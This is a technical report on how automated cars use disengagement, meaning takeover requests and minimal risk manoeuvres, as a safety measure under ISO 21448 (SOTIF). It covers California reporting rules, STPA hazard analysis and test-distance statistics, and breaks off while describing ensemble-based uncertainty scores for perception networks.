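# Uncertainty-driven disengagement as a safety measure in automated driving, and its limits

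## What SOTIF covers and what counts as disengagement

Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is the part of vehicle safety engineering that deals with dangerous behaviour by systems that have no fault. An automated vehicle with sound hardware and software that runs as written can still steer or brake dangerously, because its sensors are inadequate for the conditions or because nobody specified what it should do in them. One remedy is disengagement, in which the system detects the problem and leaves normal driving, either by handing control to a person or by stopping the vehicle itself. The main reference for engineers is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in June 2022 and marked for revision in October 2025.

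This report uses two examples throughout. In the first, a car is driving itself along a motorway late in the afternoon when the road turns west. The low sun turns the forward camera's image white, and a lorry has stopped in the lane ahead. In the second, a car with the same system reaches roadworks that are not on its map. Since the last map update, a crew has closed one lane and painted temporary lines across the old ones. Nothing has broken in either car. The camera works as its data sheet specifies, and the planning software runs as written.

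### Malfunctions and functional insufficiencies

Neither case falls under ISO 26262, the older standard for functional safety. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as a camera that fails or a bug that makes the steering controller depart from its specification. Engineers who apply it assume that the intended behaviour is safe and guard against departures from it. In low sun, the system does not depart from its intended behaviour. ISO (2022) therefore presents SOTIF as a complement to functional safety, and defines it as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that result from *functional insufficiencies*. Risk here combines the probability and severity of harm. SOTIF allows some risk, which becomes unreasonable when society's moral standards make it unacceptable in the context.

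A functional insufficiency is either a *performance insufficiency* or an *insufficiency of specification*. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability, such as the range of brightness that a camera can record. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or error in what the developers specified, such as the lack of a rule for painted lines that contradict the map. The low-sun case is a clear performance insufficiency. The roadworks case is probably a gap in the specification, though if the software cannot make out the temporary lines, there is also a performance insufficiency. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (Ploeg, de Gelder and colleagues, 2021) describes functional safety as inward-looking work on the vehicle's components and SOTIF as outward-looking work on perception and decisions. One of its examples is direct sunlight that blinds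 a camera.

The boundary between the two standards is not sharp. ISO acknowledges that a functional insufficiency could be called a systematic fault, meaning a design fault present in every copy of the product, but justifies the separate standard by saying that the remedies differ. That seems right. A second camera of the same type protects against failure of the first, but not against sun glare, because both cameras face the same glare.

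The definitions also changed between the draft and the published edition. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), the draft circulated for comment, uses "performance limitation" where the 2022 edition uses "performance insufficiency", which is mostly a change of vocabulary. The change to the definition of "functional insufficiency" has practical consequences. In the draft, a functional insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour by the system. The 2022 definition also covers any weakness that leaves the system unable to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, foreseeable misuse by the person in the car. A driver-monitoring camera that misses a sleeping driver therefore now counts as insufficient in its own right, although it neither steers nor brakes. The draft included such misuse in its scope, but not in this definition.

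### From insufficiency to harm

The camera's brightness range is limited in every car of the model on every trip, but on most trips this does no damage. The limitation causes an error only when a *triggering condition* activates it, meaning a specific condition of the driving scenario, such as low sun straight ahead. The object detector then misses the lorry, which ISO calls an output insufficiency because the error is still inside one element of the system. The planning software does not brake because its input contains no obstacle, and the error becomes *hazardous behaviour* of the whole vehicle. The *hazard* is the potential for a collision. The failure to brake would have hurt nobody on an empty road, but it produces a hazardous event because a lorry is in the lane. Harm follows only if no one regains control in time.

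Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, work through almost the same example, with a detector that misses a stopped vehicle, and point out that even the other driver can prevent the collision by pulling away or changing lane. Their main criticism of the standard's model is that it leaves out time. If the detector misses the obstacle in a single camera frame, the car briefly fails to brake, and harder braking a moment later makes up for it. If the detector keeps missing the obstacle, eventually no braking is hard enough. A system that disengaged at every missed frame would hardly ever drive, but waiting for a pattern of misses leaves less road in which to stop, and at 108 km/h a car covers 30 metres every second.

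The chain leading to harm can also require more than one weakness. If the car has a radar that tracks the lorry, and the planning software acts on it, the camera's failure to detect the lorry leads to a collision only when the radar misses it too. ISO calls this a multiple-point insufficiency, as opposed to a single-point one. The driver's behaviour can also be part of the chain. ISO's example is a motorway assistant that the driver has to supervise, with a camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention. Harm requires an inattentive driver, a condition that defeats the monitoring camera and a condition that sends the car along a wrong path, all at once. ISO classes the driver's inattention as *indirect misuse* because it does not cause the wrong path but leaves no one to correct it. *Direct misuse* can be a triggering condition, as when a driver switches on a motorway function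 in a town and the car runs a stop sign.

ISO's SOTIF standard excludes deliberate abuse and leaves some dangers, such as cyberattacks and eye damage from a laser sensor, to other standards. It covers remote operators when their help or instructions can create a hazard.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether the developers have identified them and whether they are hazardous for the system.

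| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Low sun in front of a forward camera | A dry road in daylight with clear markings |
| **Unknown** | A layout of cones and crossed lines that nobody thought to test | Unfamiliar scenes that the system happens to handle well |

In ISO's 2021 draft, known hazardous scenarios are Area 2 and unknown hazardous scenarios are Area 3, and each area has its own clause. In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's summary of the process, developers test the system against the known unsafe scenarios, search for unknown ones, and modify the system whenever the risk exceeds the criteria they set at the start. The risk that remains, including any added by the safety measures themselves, is the *residual risk*. Monitoring continues after the cars go on sale, and new discoveries go back into the process.

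Low sun is a known scenario, so anyone who fits a forward camera can list it, build a detector for it and test that detector on a track. Roadworks are known as a class, but a particular arrangement of a van, six cones and two sets of lane markings may appear in no catalogue, and no one can write a dedicated detector for it in advance. The system has to rely instead on some general sign that its picture of the road is unreliable, such as a measure of its own uncertainty. These uncatalogued scenarios account for much of the appeal of uncertainty-driven disengagement and much of the difficulty of proving that it works.

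### The driving task, its limits and the fallback

The *dynamic driving task* is everything a driver does in real time: steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. Choosing the destination is not part of it.

The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions for which the developers specified the system, for example motorways by day, below a certain speed, without snow. ISO also includes the state of the system, such as its computing and sensing capabilities. A car whose camera can see only 40 metres may therefore have left its ODD even though the road and weather meet the ODD's conditions. An *ODD exit* happens when the actual conditions leave the domain, whether or not the system detects it. If the ODD excludes roadworks, the car with the outdated map leaves its ODD as soon as it reaches them,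 and may keep driving outside it for some time.

*Fallback* is the response to such trouble. Either someone takes over the driving task, or the vehicle goes to a *minimal risk condition* (MRC). ISO's definition applies after a failure, after detection of a functional insufficiency, or on detection of potentially hazardous behaviour. An insufficiency that goes undetected therefore triggers no fallback. *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) rules for test vehicles, defines fallback more narrowly, as a response to a system failure that affects driving or to an ODD exit.

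The two bodies also differ on the MRC. The California DMV defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces crash risk when a trip cannot or should not continue. ISO defines it as a vehicle state that reduces risk when the vehicle cannot complete its trip, without requiring a stop, and compares it to the "safe state" of ISO 26262. That comparison slightly overstates how safe an MRC is. A car that stops in a live motorway lane because the sun has blinded its camera is in a stable, stopped condition, but drivers approaching from behind face the same glare and may not see it in time.

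A *minimal risk manoeuvre* (MRM), a term ISO 21448 does not define, is the automated manoeuvre that takes the vehicle to the MRC when no driver takes over. A *takeover request* is the system's signal asking a driver to resume driving, and *handover* is the whole transfer from that request until the driver has stable manual control. A system in a *degraded mode* drives more slowly, keeps longer gaps or is permitted fewer manoeuvres, but this does not count as disengagement because the automation is still driving.

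### Who has to take over

Who receives control depends on the level of automation. The usual scale, from SAE International, runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (automation with no limit on its ODD). Levels 2 to 4 matter most here.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | What the person owes while the system drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Constant supervision, and action without waiting for a request |
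| 3 | System | System | Fallback-ready user | Readiness to resume driving |
| 4 | System | System | System | Nothing, inside the ODD |

In the low-sun case, the driver of a Level 2 car should see the lorry and brake, whether or not the car gives a warning. If the system switches itself off at that moment, it hands back a task the driver should already have been supervising. A Level 3 user is allowed to read, so the system has to detect that its camera is blind and issue a request early enough for the user to act on it. At Level 4 the passenger may be asleep, so the system has to reach an MRC by itself.

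Level 3 is the awkward level. ISO describes the fallback-ready user as someone able to intervene "within a time span appropriate for the defined non-driving occupation", but does not specify how long that is, and measured takeover times vary widely. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) adds that this user must be receptive to evident system failures as well as to requests to intervene. A violent pull in the steering would presumably count as an evident failure, but the user cannot feel a washed-out camera image, so in the low-sun case they depend almost entirely on the request.

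The California DMV's rules require a test driver to monitor the road and be able to perform the fallback immediately, even when the car is designed for Level 4. Driverless cars may have remote assistants or remote drivers. A remote assistant can give the system information or signal that an MRC is needed, but only a remote driver may steer and brake.

### Three meanings of disengagement

From here on, "disengagement" means that the automation detects a problem and ends normal driving through a handover or an MRM. People also use the word when a driver *overrides* the automation by braking, steering or pressing a button. An override reflects the driver's judgement about the car, and the system may have detected nothing wrong. In the low-sun case, a driver who brakes for the lorry overrides a system that was still driving on with high confidence.

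The third meaning is a statistic. For years California required companies that tested automated cars on its roads to file an annual count of disengagements. *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 227.50* defined a disengagement as a deactivation of autonomous mode when a technology failure was detected, or when safe operation required the test driver to take immediate control. For driverless cars, it was a deactivation required for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public. The count therefore mixed exits by the system with overrides by the driver, which complicates comparing companies by their miles per disengagement.

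The disengagement count was a poor measure of safety. Companies tested on different roads, and a mile on an empty suburban street is not comparable to a mile in a crowded city centre. They also had to decide for themselves when safe operation "required" a takeover. Even California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the old duty more broadly than the text of the regulation does, as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. Worst of all, the count gave companies an incentive not to disengage. A company could improve its figure by telling test drivers to wait longer before stepping in, which puts people at risk without making the software any better.

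California has now dropped its annual disengagement reports. Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* reported their removal at the draft stage, and the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the final rules on 28 April 2026. Some provisions took effect immediately, and others follow in stages. The new data requirements cover system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles travelled. Companies applying to deploy a Level 3 system report failures from the preceding 12 months, while applicants at Levels 4 and 5 report immobilisations instead. The DMV said it made the change because disengagement reports gave no "meaningful safety insights" and included cautious operating practice along with real performance problems.

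The replacement also has a gap from a SOTIF point of view. The testing rules define a reportable failure as a "malfunction" that prevents the system from reliably performing its part of the driving task, and they include situations in which its performance is "degraded or inhibited". A camera blinded by the sun has not malfunctioned in the ISO 26262 sense, but its performance is degraded, so a takeover in low sun probably belongs in the report. The roadworks case is harder to classify. If the test driver takes over as a precaution before the car does anything wrong, the department's explanation suggests that nothing needs reporting, even if the software could not have handled the lines ahead.

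The California DMV's new rules require manufacturers to describe a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The safety case must address "safety of the intended function" (SOTIF) alongside functional safety. Applicants for driverless testing must also state how the vehicle safely disengages autonomous mode when it meets conditions outside its ODD, and how they identify bad weather that calls for an MRC.

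## How ISO 21448 uses disengagement to reduce risk

A developer who follows ISO 21448 specifies the function, looks for ways it could be dangerous, changes it, and repeats the process with the changed version. Disengagement comes up at almost every stage. The tasks in the table below follow the clause headings of the 2022 edition, and the last column applies them to the car in low sun.

| Clause | What the developers do | Where disengagement comes in |
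|---|---|---|
| 5 | Specify the function and design the system | They write down when the car requests a takeover and what it does while it waits |
| 6 | Identify hazards, evaluate risk, set acceptance criteria | They ask what a failed takeover could lead to, and how often they can accept one |
| 7 | Find insufficiencies and triggering conditions, judge the system's response | They list low sun, and anything that could stop the car from detecting it |
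| 8 | Modify the function | They may add or change a takeover request |
| 9 | Plan verification and validation | They decide how to test takeovers, and on which drivers |
| 10 | Evaluate known scenarios | They run the car into low sun on a track and in simulation |
| 11 | Evaluate unknown scenarios | They drive long distances to find failures that nobody predicted |
| 12 | Decide whether to release | They judge the residual risk, including the risk from takeovers |
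| 13 | Monitor cars in the field | They look for takeovers that went wrong or never happened |

At the end of Clause 7, the developers judge whether the system's response to a triggering condition is acceptable. Suppose they drive the car towards a dummy lorry in low sun. If the radar picks up the lorry and the car brakes in good time, they have nothing to change. If the car drives on, they go to Clause 8. If the car issues a takeover request, the judgement is harder, because it depends on who is in the driver's seat and how much road is left before the lorry.

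ISO 21448's definition of fallback relies on the driver. The 2021 draft illustrates fallback with an ODD exit and a sensor blocked by ice, either of which can lead to hazardous behaviour. The 2022 edition keeps both examples and adds that the behaviour "requires a response by the driver". This fits a Level 3 car but not a Level 4 car, which has to perform its own fallback.

The standard may emphasize the driver because of its history. ISO (2019) first issued the method as a Publicly Available Specification, an early form of publication, for Levels 1 and 2, where a driver always supervises. The 2022 edition, which ISO still listed as current in June 2026, extended the scope to every level of automation and added the clause on field monitoring. A companion document, ISO/TS 5083, gives broader guidance on designing and validating Level 3 and Level 4 systems as a whole, covering SOTIF, functional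 safety and cybersecurity.

### The four kinds of measure in Clause 8

Clause 8 groups the possible changes under four headings: system modification, functional restrictions, handing over authority, and addressing reasonably foreseeable misuse. The section on handing over authority is less than a page long, since the next heading is on the same page.

*Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020), a study for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, gives 126 examples of such measures. It applies the 2019 specification to a generic Level 3 motorway system that relies on cameras, radar and maps, drives at up to about 130 km/h and has the driver as its main fallback. The study was a paper analysis with no simulation or testing.

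*System modification* means improving the car's own performance. For glare, this could mean a camera with a wider brightness range, a radar that can confirm a stopped lorry, or a different mounting position. Becker and colleagues also count detecting sensor disturbances and recognising the approach of the ODD's limits as design improvements. The glare detector that triggers a takeover request is therefore itself a system modification, and without one, glare would not trigger a request.

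*Functional restriction* means limiting what the system does. In low sun, the car could slow down, stop changing lanes, or not drive itself at all. Low sun is unusually easy to plan for because a computer can work out where the sun will be relative to the road from the time, the location and the road's direction. Developers could exclude westbound stretches in the hour before sunset, and the car could then warn its user minutes before the bend instead of seconds after it. The drawback is that the system would be unavailable for part of many people's drive home.

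Becker and colleagues note that drivers may not know about or understand restrictions on the system's use. Their example is a rule that allows the system on reversible lanes only where there is an adequate barrier against oncoming traffic. Few drivers could tell which barriers are adequate, or at what angle the sun makes a camera fail, so the car has to enforce such limits itself.

*Handing over authority* gives the driving task to a person and leaves the camera unchanged. That person faces the same sun, though with a visor and perhaps sunglasses, and needs time to take over. Becker and colleagues cite estimates of 10 to 15 seconds for a Level 3 takeover but don't endorse a figure of their own. At 108 km/h, the car travels 300 to 450 metres in that time.

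The system has to drive those 300 to 450 metres just after losing the use of its camera. Becker and colleagues expect a Level 3 system to stay in operation, if necessary with reduced functions, until the driver can resume. One of their measures allows the system to follow a vehicle ahead or roadside landmarks for a limited time when it has too little confidence in the lane markings. In low sun, however, the camera cannot detect landmarks either, and the only vehicle ahead may be the stopped lorry. A handover therefore works only if the system can still drive competently until the driver takes over.

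*Addressing misuse* concerns how the driver uses the system. Becker and colleagues suggest a camera to monitor how engaged the driver is, escalating warnings, and an on-screen training course that the driver must finish before using the system on the road. In the glare case, these measures make it more likely that the driver is awake and understands the warning, but they don't reduce the effect of glare on the road-facing camera.

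Handover depends on the other measures because it needs a detector to trigger it, enough time to complete it and a user who can respond. Its appeal is that a single mechanism seems to deal with glare, roadworks and situations the developers did not foresee. At Level 4 handover is not available, so the car must handle the situation, avoid it or bring itself to a minimal risk condition.

### The disengagement function has insufficiencies of its own

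Developers specify the car's takeover requests, so these requests are part of the intended functionality and can fall short in the same ways as lane keeping or braking. For example, a glare detector has performance limits, and the rules for when to warn the driver can have gaps.

Under Clause 8, after choosing a measure, developers update the input to the specification and design work in Clause 5. A new takeover request therefore goes back to the start of the loop, and the hazard analysis has to cover it. The analysis can't stop at disengagement, because a car is still moving when its automation disengages on a motorway.

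Each safety measure needs its own hazard analysis, which can lead to further measures that also need analysis. Developers can end this cycle when the residual risk is low enough to meet the acceptance criteria. They must include any harm caused by the takeover request in that risk, but need not show that the request is harmless.

The clearest example of such harm is *mode confusion*, in which the driver is mistaken about what the automation is doing. The introduction to ISO's draft includes a driver who "thinks the function is activated when it is deactivated" as an example of something that can lead directly to a hazard, and the 2022 edition keeps this example. If the automation switches off in the glare and the driver does not realise, nobody is steering. That is worse than leaving the system in control with impaired vision, because it might at least have stayed in its lane.

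van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues (2025), in *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs*, examined mode confusion for the Dutch government, which is considering human-factors checks as part of vehicle approval. (An HMI is a human-machine interface, here the displays, sounds and controls through which car and driver communicate.) They trace the confusion to three causes, all of which could arise in low sun. The driver may misread the car's behaviour, for example by taking a slowdown in glare for ordinary braking behind traffic. They may have wrong beliefs about the system, such as that its camera copes with any light. Or they may know which mode is active without grasping that it requires them to watch the road.

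One of the measures in Becker and colleagues' list could cause this trouble. If the car has not verified its map for a set number of days, it drops from Level 3 to Level 2 and notifies the driver. A user who could read at the wheel one day would then have to supervise constantly the next, on the same road and in the same car, and a dashboard message might be the only difference they can see. The measure looks prudent for a car approaching unmapped roadworks, but it would not help much if the crew had painted the new lines that morning, because the map could still count as recently verified.

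The hazard analysis of a takeover request can start from a small table. This one is for the car in low sun.

| What goes wrong | How it could happen | What it could lead to | A possible countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request not issued | The glare detector misses the washed-out image and the software reports an empty road | The car drives towards the lorry while the user reads | A check that does not depend on the camera, such as the sun's calculated position |
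| Request issued late | The system waits in case the glare clears | The user gets control with too little road left | Slow down as soon as the image degrades |
| Request issued needlessly | The detector reacts to a flash of sun between two bridges | A hurried takeover in traffic, and less trust in the next request | Wait until the glare has lasted for a moment |
| Request issued but not understood | The user takes the tone for a different warning, or thinks the car is still steering | Nobody controls the car | A distinct warning, and no release of control until the user is driving |

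Measures against late handover requests conflict with measures against needless ones. Becker and colleagues give an illustrative rule in which the system begins a handover once its confidence in its output has been below 98 per cent for one second. They include the delay because perception is noisy and confidence dips briefly even when nothing is wrong. The vehicle travels 30 metres in that second. A longer delay would prevent more needless requests but make the necessary ones later, so no delay removes both problems. The best compromise depends on how dangerous it is to carry on compared with handing over.

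Slowing down avoids some of this conflict. A car that slows at the first sign of glare gains time without involving the user, and it can speed up again if the glare passes. Becker and colleagues similarly suggest allowing the system to reduce speed so that it can still see far enough to drive for the whole transition period. Slowing also creates a hazard, because the drivers behind may not expect it.

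### Analysing the takeover request with STPA

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, is a more systematic way to build such a table. The analyst describes the system as control loops in which a controller (a computer or a person) gives commands and receives feedback about their effects. Accidents happen when a controller gives an unsafe command or fails to give one that safety requires. The method suits SOTIF because this can happen without any part breaking.

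ISO 21448 suggests using STPA, as Ahlbrecht notes in *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF*, which proposes a mapping between STPA's vocabulary and the standard's. The appendix of SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices for Evaluations of Safety-Critical Systems* (2023) applies STPA to SOTIF.

Becker and colleagues used STPA with two controllers, the motorway system and the human driver. The analysis runs as follows:

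1. List the losses to prevent, in this case types of crash.
2. List the commands that each controller can give. For the system these are a steering adjustment, a lane change and a takeover request.
3. List the circumstances that decide whether a command is safe. For the takeover request, the driver is attentive, inattentive or in an unknown state, and the car is fully within its ODD, approaching the limit or at the limit.
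4. Go through every combination with a set of guidewords for ways in which a command can be unsafe, such as its absence or its lateness, and note which ones could cause a hazard.
5. For each unsafe command, look for causes in the technology, the surroundings and the driver's behaviour.

Three driver states and three ODD states make nine combinations. Becker and colleagues use six guidewords instead of the original method's four, so the analyst has 54 questions to answer about this one command. Many have the same answer, and an algorithm merges those. The exercise is tedious, but it makes the analyst consider cases that might be missed in a brainstorm, such as a late request when the car has not determined whether its driver is awake.

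The analysis found several ways a handover can go wrong. The system may return control when the transition period ends, whatever the driver is doing. It may return control in a situation the driver cannot handle, or delay the handover because it predicts that conditions will improve. Emergency braking may also activate just after the driver has taken over, leaving them unsure who is in control. Conditions may change so suddenly that the car reaches the limit of its ODD before it can give adequate notice. Becker and colleagues single out this last problem as one that may need detailed evaluation, especially where the driver is the only fallback.

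One of the study's five safety goals directly addresses disengagement. It requires the system to give the driver enough time to take over before it disengages or leaves its ODD. The study lists the number of seconds as "TBD" (to be determined). That is reasonable for a generic system, but nearly all of the difficulty in this goal is in choosing that number.

Three choices in the study limit what it can tell a developer about the glare case.

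- **Scope.** It covers lane centring and lane changing at constant speed. Failure to brake for a stopped lorry in the car's own lane is therefore not among its four hazards.
- **The ODD categories.** Becker and colleagues describe glare as something the car can meet while inside its ODD, on a motorway in good weather. A takeover request in glare would then fall under "fully within", where it may look unnecessary. They also have no category for a car that is already outside its ODD and has not detected it, which is the position of the car in the unmapped roadworks.
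- **The treatment of handover.** The analysts first considered improper transfer of control as a hazard in its own right, then reclassified it as a cause of other hazards, such as a lane departure "while the system is engaged". If an unready driver drifts out of the lane two seconds after taking over, the system is no longer engaged.

The reclassification sensibly limits the list of hazards to things the vehicle does and keeps handover problems on the list of triggering events. Even so, a separate hazard for unsafe transfer of control seems better for any system that relies on disengagement. An earlier functional safety study had identified unexpected loss of automated lane centring as a hazard, and Becker and colleagues excluded it from their SOTIF analysis because they attributed it to electronic failure. But a system with no fault can disengage just as unexpectedly when bright sun lowers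 its confidence.

### Acceptance criteria and test distance

An *acceptance criterion* states how much risk is tolerable. ISO allows it to be a number, such as an accident rate per kilometre, or a comparison with something drivers already cope with. One of ISO's examples compares an unwanted tug from a lane-keeping system with a gust of side wind. A *validation target* is the test result that would show the car meets the criterion, such as a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour. One criterion may need several targets. For disengagement, developers would probably want separate targets for missed requests, needless requests and failed takeovers.

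Suppose the criterion is fewer than one hazardous event per 10 million kilometres. Driving 10 million kilometres without an event is not enough to show it, because a car with a somewhat higher rate could easily get that far by luck. If events occur independently at a constant rate of λ per kilometre, the probability of seeing none in *n* kilometres is

P(no events) = e^(−λn)

The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of λ at which this probability falls to 5%. Solving e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λ = 2.996/*n*, or about 3/*n*. A bound of one event per 10 million kilometres therefore requires about 30 million event-free kilometres, or 300,000 hours of driving at an average of 100 km/h. A single event raises the requirement to about 47 million kilometres.

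Real crash rates lead to similar test distances. Becker and colleagues cite a rate of 43 lane-change crashes per billion miles for light vehicles on US highways. A developer would need to drive about 70 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that an automated car does no worse. They warn that the comparison is rough, because crash databases omit minor collisions that nobody reports to the police and the highways in the statistics may not match the system's ODD.

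The formula also assumes that the test kilometres resemble those customers will drive and that the car stays the same during testing, both of which are unlikely. A winter of testing in Sweden would include a lot of low sun, but few of the dusty windscreens of southern Spain. If the developers change the glare detector halfway through, the kilometres already driven are no longer evidence about the car they intend to sell. Becker and colleagues note that testers may have to start again after a modification, in case it has created new dangerous scenarios. The experts they interviewed generally regarded how long to test as an unsolved problem, since the 2019 specification only recommended that engineers choose a length and justify it.

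Disengagement makes the problem harder because it happens rarely. A test kilometre on an overcast day provides almost no information about how the car hands over in glare. If the car requests a glare takeover once every 100,000 kilometres, 30 million kilometres contain only 300 requests. If all 300 takeovers succeed, the same reasoning gives an upper bound of about 1% on the probability that a takeover fails. If a better camera reduces requests to one every million kilometres, the same distance contains only 30, and the bound rises to nearly 10%.

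This does not make the better camera more dangerous, since fewer requests also mean fewer chances for one to fail, and the bound on failures *per kilometre* stays at 3/*n* in both cases. But the developers know much less about the fallback. That matters when the cars go on sale somewhere sunnier, where requests are more frequent and a 10% failure rate would become apparent.

Developers can get around part of this by creating the demand on purpose, for example by driving into low sun every clear evening or producing thousands of takeovers in a simulator. This gives them a better estimate of how often a takeover fails once the car has requested it. These tests do not measure how often customers will meet glare, or how often the car will fail to detect it. A request the car never makes does not appear in a log of requests. An uneventful drive also does not prove that the system coped. Becker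 and colleagues give the example of a car that has low confidence in the lane markings but follows the correct ones by chance.

Test drivers in California have to watch the road, so a successful takeover by one of them is weak evidence that a Level 3 user who has been reading for half an hour would also take over successfully. Even thirty million kilometres of such testing could leave the riskiest part of the handover almost untested.

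### Monitoring after release

Because testing leaves much uncertain, much depends on Clause 13, under which developers observe the cars in use, evaluate SOTIF issues and resolve them. A fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive 300 automated kilometres a month covers 30 million kilometres a month. The statistics therefore improve quickly, but customers bear the risk while the data is collected.

Developers would learn as little from a count of takeover requests alone as from California's old disengagement reports. The count could fall because the camera has improved or because the glare detector has stopped working. Developers would need to know what prompted each request, how long the user had to respond, how long they took and what the car did in the following seconds. They also need a way to find cases where the car should have requested a takeover but didn't. The best clue is probably a driver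 override with no request before it, such as when a user looks up, sees the lorry and brakes. If several users do that on the same westbound bend on sunny evenings, the developers have found a triggering condition that the car fails to detect, and they return to Clause 5.

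## Measuring uncertainty in the perception software

When no dedicated detector covers a scene, such as the unmapped roadworks, the warning usually comes from the perception software, the neural networks that turn camera images into a list of vehicles, people and lane markings. Researchers have proposed many ways to compute an uncertainty score from these networks several times a second, so that the car can slow down or disengage when the score is high. How these scores fit into SOTIF work is less settled. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) covered 51 papers published between 2018 and 2023 and still listed the implications of perception uncertainty for SOTIF analysis as a topic for future research.

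### From a raw score to an entropy

For each possible object, such as a vehicle, the network computes a raw score *z*. The logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), converts this score into a number between 0 and 1, which engineers read as the probability that the object is there. A raw score of 0 gives 0.5, and 3.9 gives about 0.98.

*Entropy* turns this probability into a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question such as "is there a vehicle ahead?", with probability *p* of a yes, the entropy is

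H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The natural logarithm gives entropy in units called nats. Entropy is zero when *p* is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.693 nats when *p* is 0.5.

The problem with this score is that it comes from the same network whose reliability is in doubt. Ordinary training optimizes a network to give correct answers on the training images, but doesn't make it output 0.5 for an image unlike any of them. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) note in *Query2Uncertainty* that deep networks for object detection are known to be overconfident.

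### Comparing several networks

Developers can estimate uncertainty by getting several answers for the same image and comparing them. In *Monte Carlo dropout*, the software runs one network repeatedly and switches off a random selection of its units on each pass. In a *deep ensemble*, developers train several networks of the same design from different random starting values and run them all. The networks should agree when the training images determine the answer, but their outputs tend to spread out when the training images leave several answers possible, because each network may have learned a different one.

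Peng, Li and colleagues (2022) note in *SOTIF Entropy* that dropout is easy to add to a network but requires running it more times than an ensemble has members. They consider five networks enough for an ensemble. The five can run in parallel, so the main requirement is computing hardware.

Suppose an ensemble has M members, and member *m* outputs the probability p_m. If p̄ is the average of these probabilities, then

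H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + I

The left-hand side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the members' mean entropy, which measures *aleatoric* uncertainty, caused by noise or ambiguity in the data. The remaining term, I, is the *mutual information* between the answer and the choice of member, which measures *epistemic* uncertainty, caused by what the model has not learned. Mutual information is zero when all members output the same probability, and grows as their probabilities diverge.

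Here is how the formula works for three ensembles and the question "is there a vehicle ahead?". The figures are in nats and rounded.

| Members' outputs | Total entropy | Mean entropy (aleatoric) | Mutual information (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Half 0.95, half 0.05 | 0.693 | 0.199 | 0.495 |
| All 0.02, although a lorry is there | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0 |

Every network in an ensemble might output 0.5 for a dark smudge in mist. More training would probably not help, because the image does not contain enough information to identify the smudge. The total entropy is the same when half the networks are nearly certain of one answer and half are nearly certain of the opposite, but it then comes from disagreement between them. This could happen at the roadworks if some networks have learned to rely on painted lines and others on cones, and training on more images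 of roadworks could resolve the disagreement.

The distinction helps developers decide what to improve. It matters less on the road, because in both situations the software cannot determine whether there is a vehicle ahead.

The division between aleatory (aleatoric) and epistemic uncertainty is also less clear than the algebra suggests, because it depends on the model. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2023) describes aleatory uncertainty as irreducible only for a given choice of model. If sunlight has turned every pixel white, no network can recover the lorry from the camera image, but adding radar changes the model and may remove most of the uncertainty.

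The last row of the table shows the method's main limit. All members output 0.02, so the total entropy is low, the mutual information is zero and no alarm sounds. An ensemble would produce the same numbers on an empty road, where they would be correct. The score rises when the outputs are close to 0.5 or differ from one another, so it stays low when all members share a confident error.

The five networks are likely to share errors because they have the same design, learned from the same images and receive the same camera image. If the training set contained no pale lorries against a bright sky, all five may mistake one for sky. Peng and colleagues cite a fatal crash in 2016 in which a car's perception system made that mistake.

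Gansch and Adee use a separate term, *ontological* uncertainty, for cases in which a model leaves out something relevant altogether. In their example, a model of two planets makes wrong predictions because it omits a third. More observations of the first two would make the model more precise but wouldn't correct the omission. Gansch and Adee think that run-time measures, including networks that output their own epistemic uncertainty, can hardly cope with such omissions, because the system contains only the knowledge its developers put in. They have more confidence in field observation, which Clause 13 of ISO 21448 covers.

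Using different network designs reduces the overlap but does not remove it. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes an ensemble of several detector types approaching a partly hidden stop sign in heavy rain. The mean probability of a stop sign stayed near zero for a substantial distance and passed the detection threshold only 11 to 12 metres from the sign. At 50 km/h, a car needs about 12 metres to stop even if it brakes hard at once.

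The members of that ensemble disagreed strongly at times, so an alarm based on disagreement might have given some extra warning, but not while their mean probability was near zero. Probabilities cannot be negative, so when their mean is near zero, all of them are fairly close to zero and the members cannot disagree much.

### SOTIF entropy

Peng and colleagues' "SOTIF entropy" of 2022 was an early attempt to turn an ensemble's output into a risk measure that a car could use while driving. They trained five copies of YOLOv5s, a small and fast object detector, on about 70,000 road images and 270 images of traffic cones. The copies differed only in their random seeds. For each camera image, the system computes the score as follows:

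1. Each network outputs its own list of boxes, with a probability for each of 11 categories such as car, person and traffic cone.
2. The software groups boxes that overlap closely and have the same most probable category. Each group counts as one object.
3. It averages the probabilities for each category *c* within the group to get p̄_c, and adds up the entropies: E = Σ H(p̄_c).
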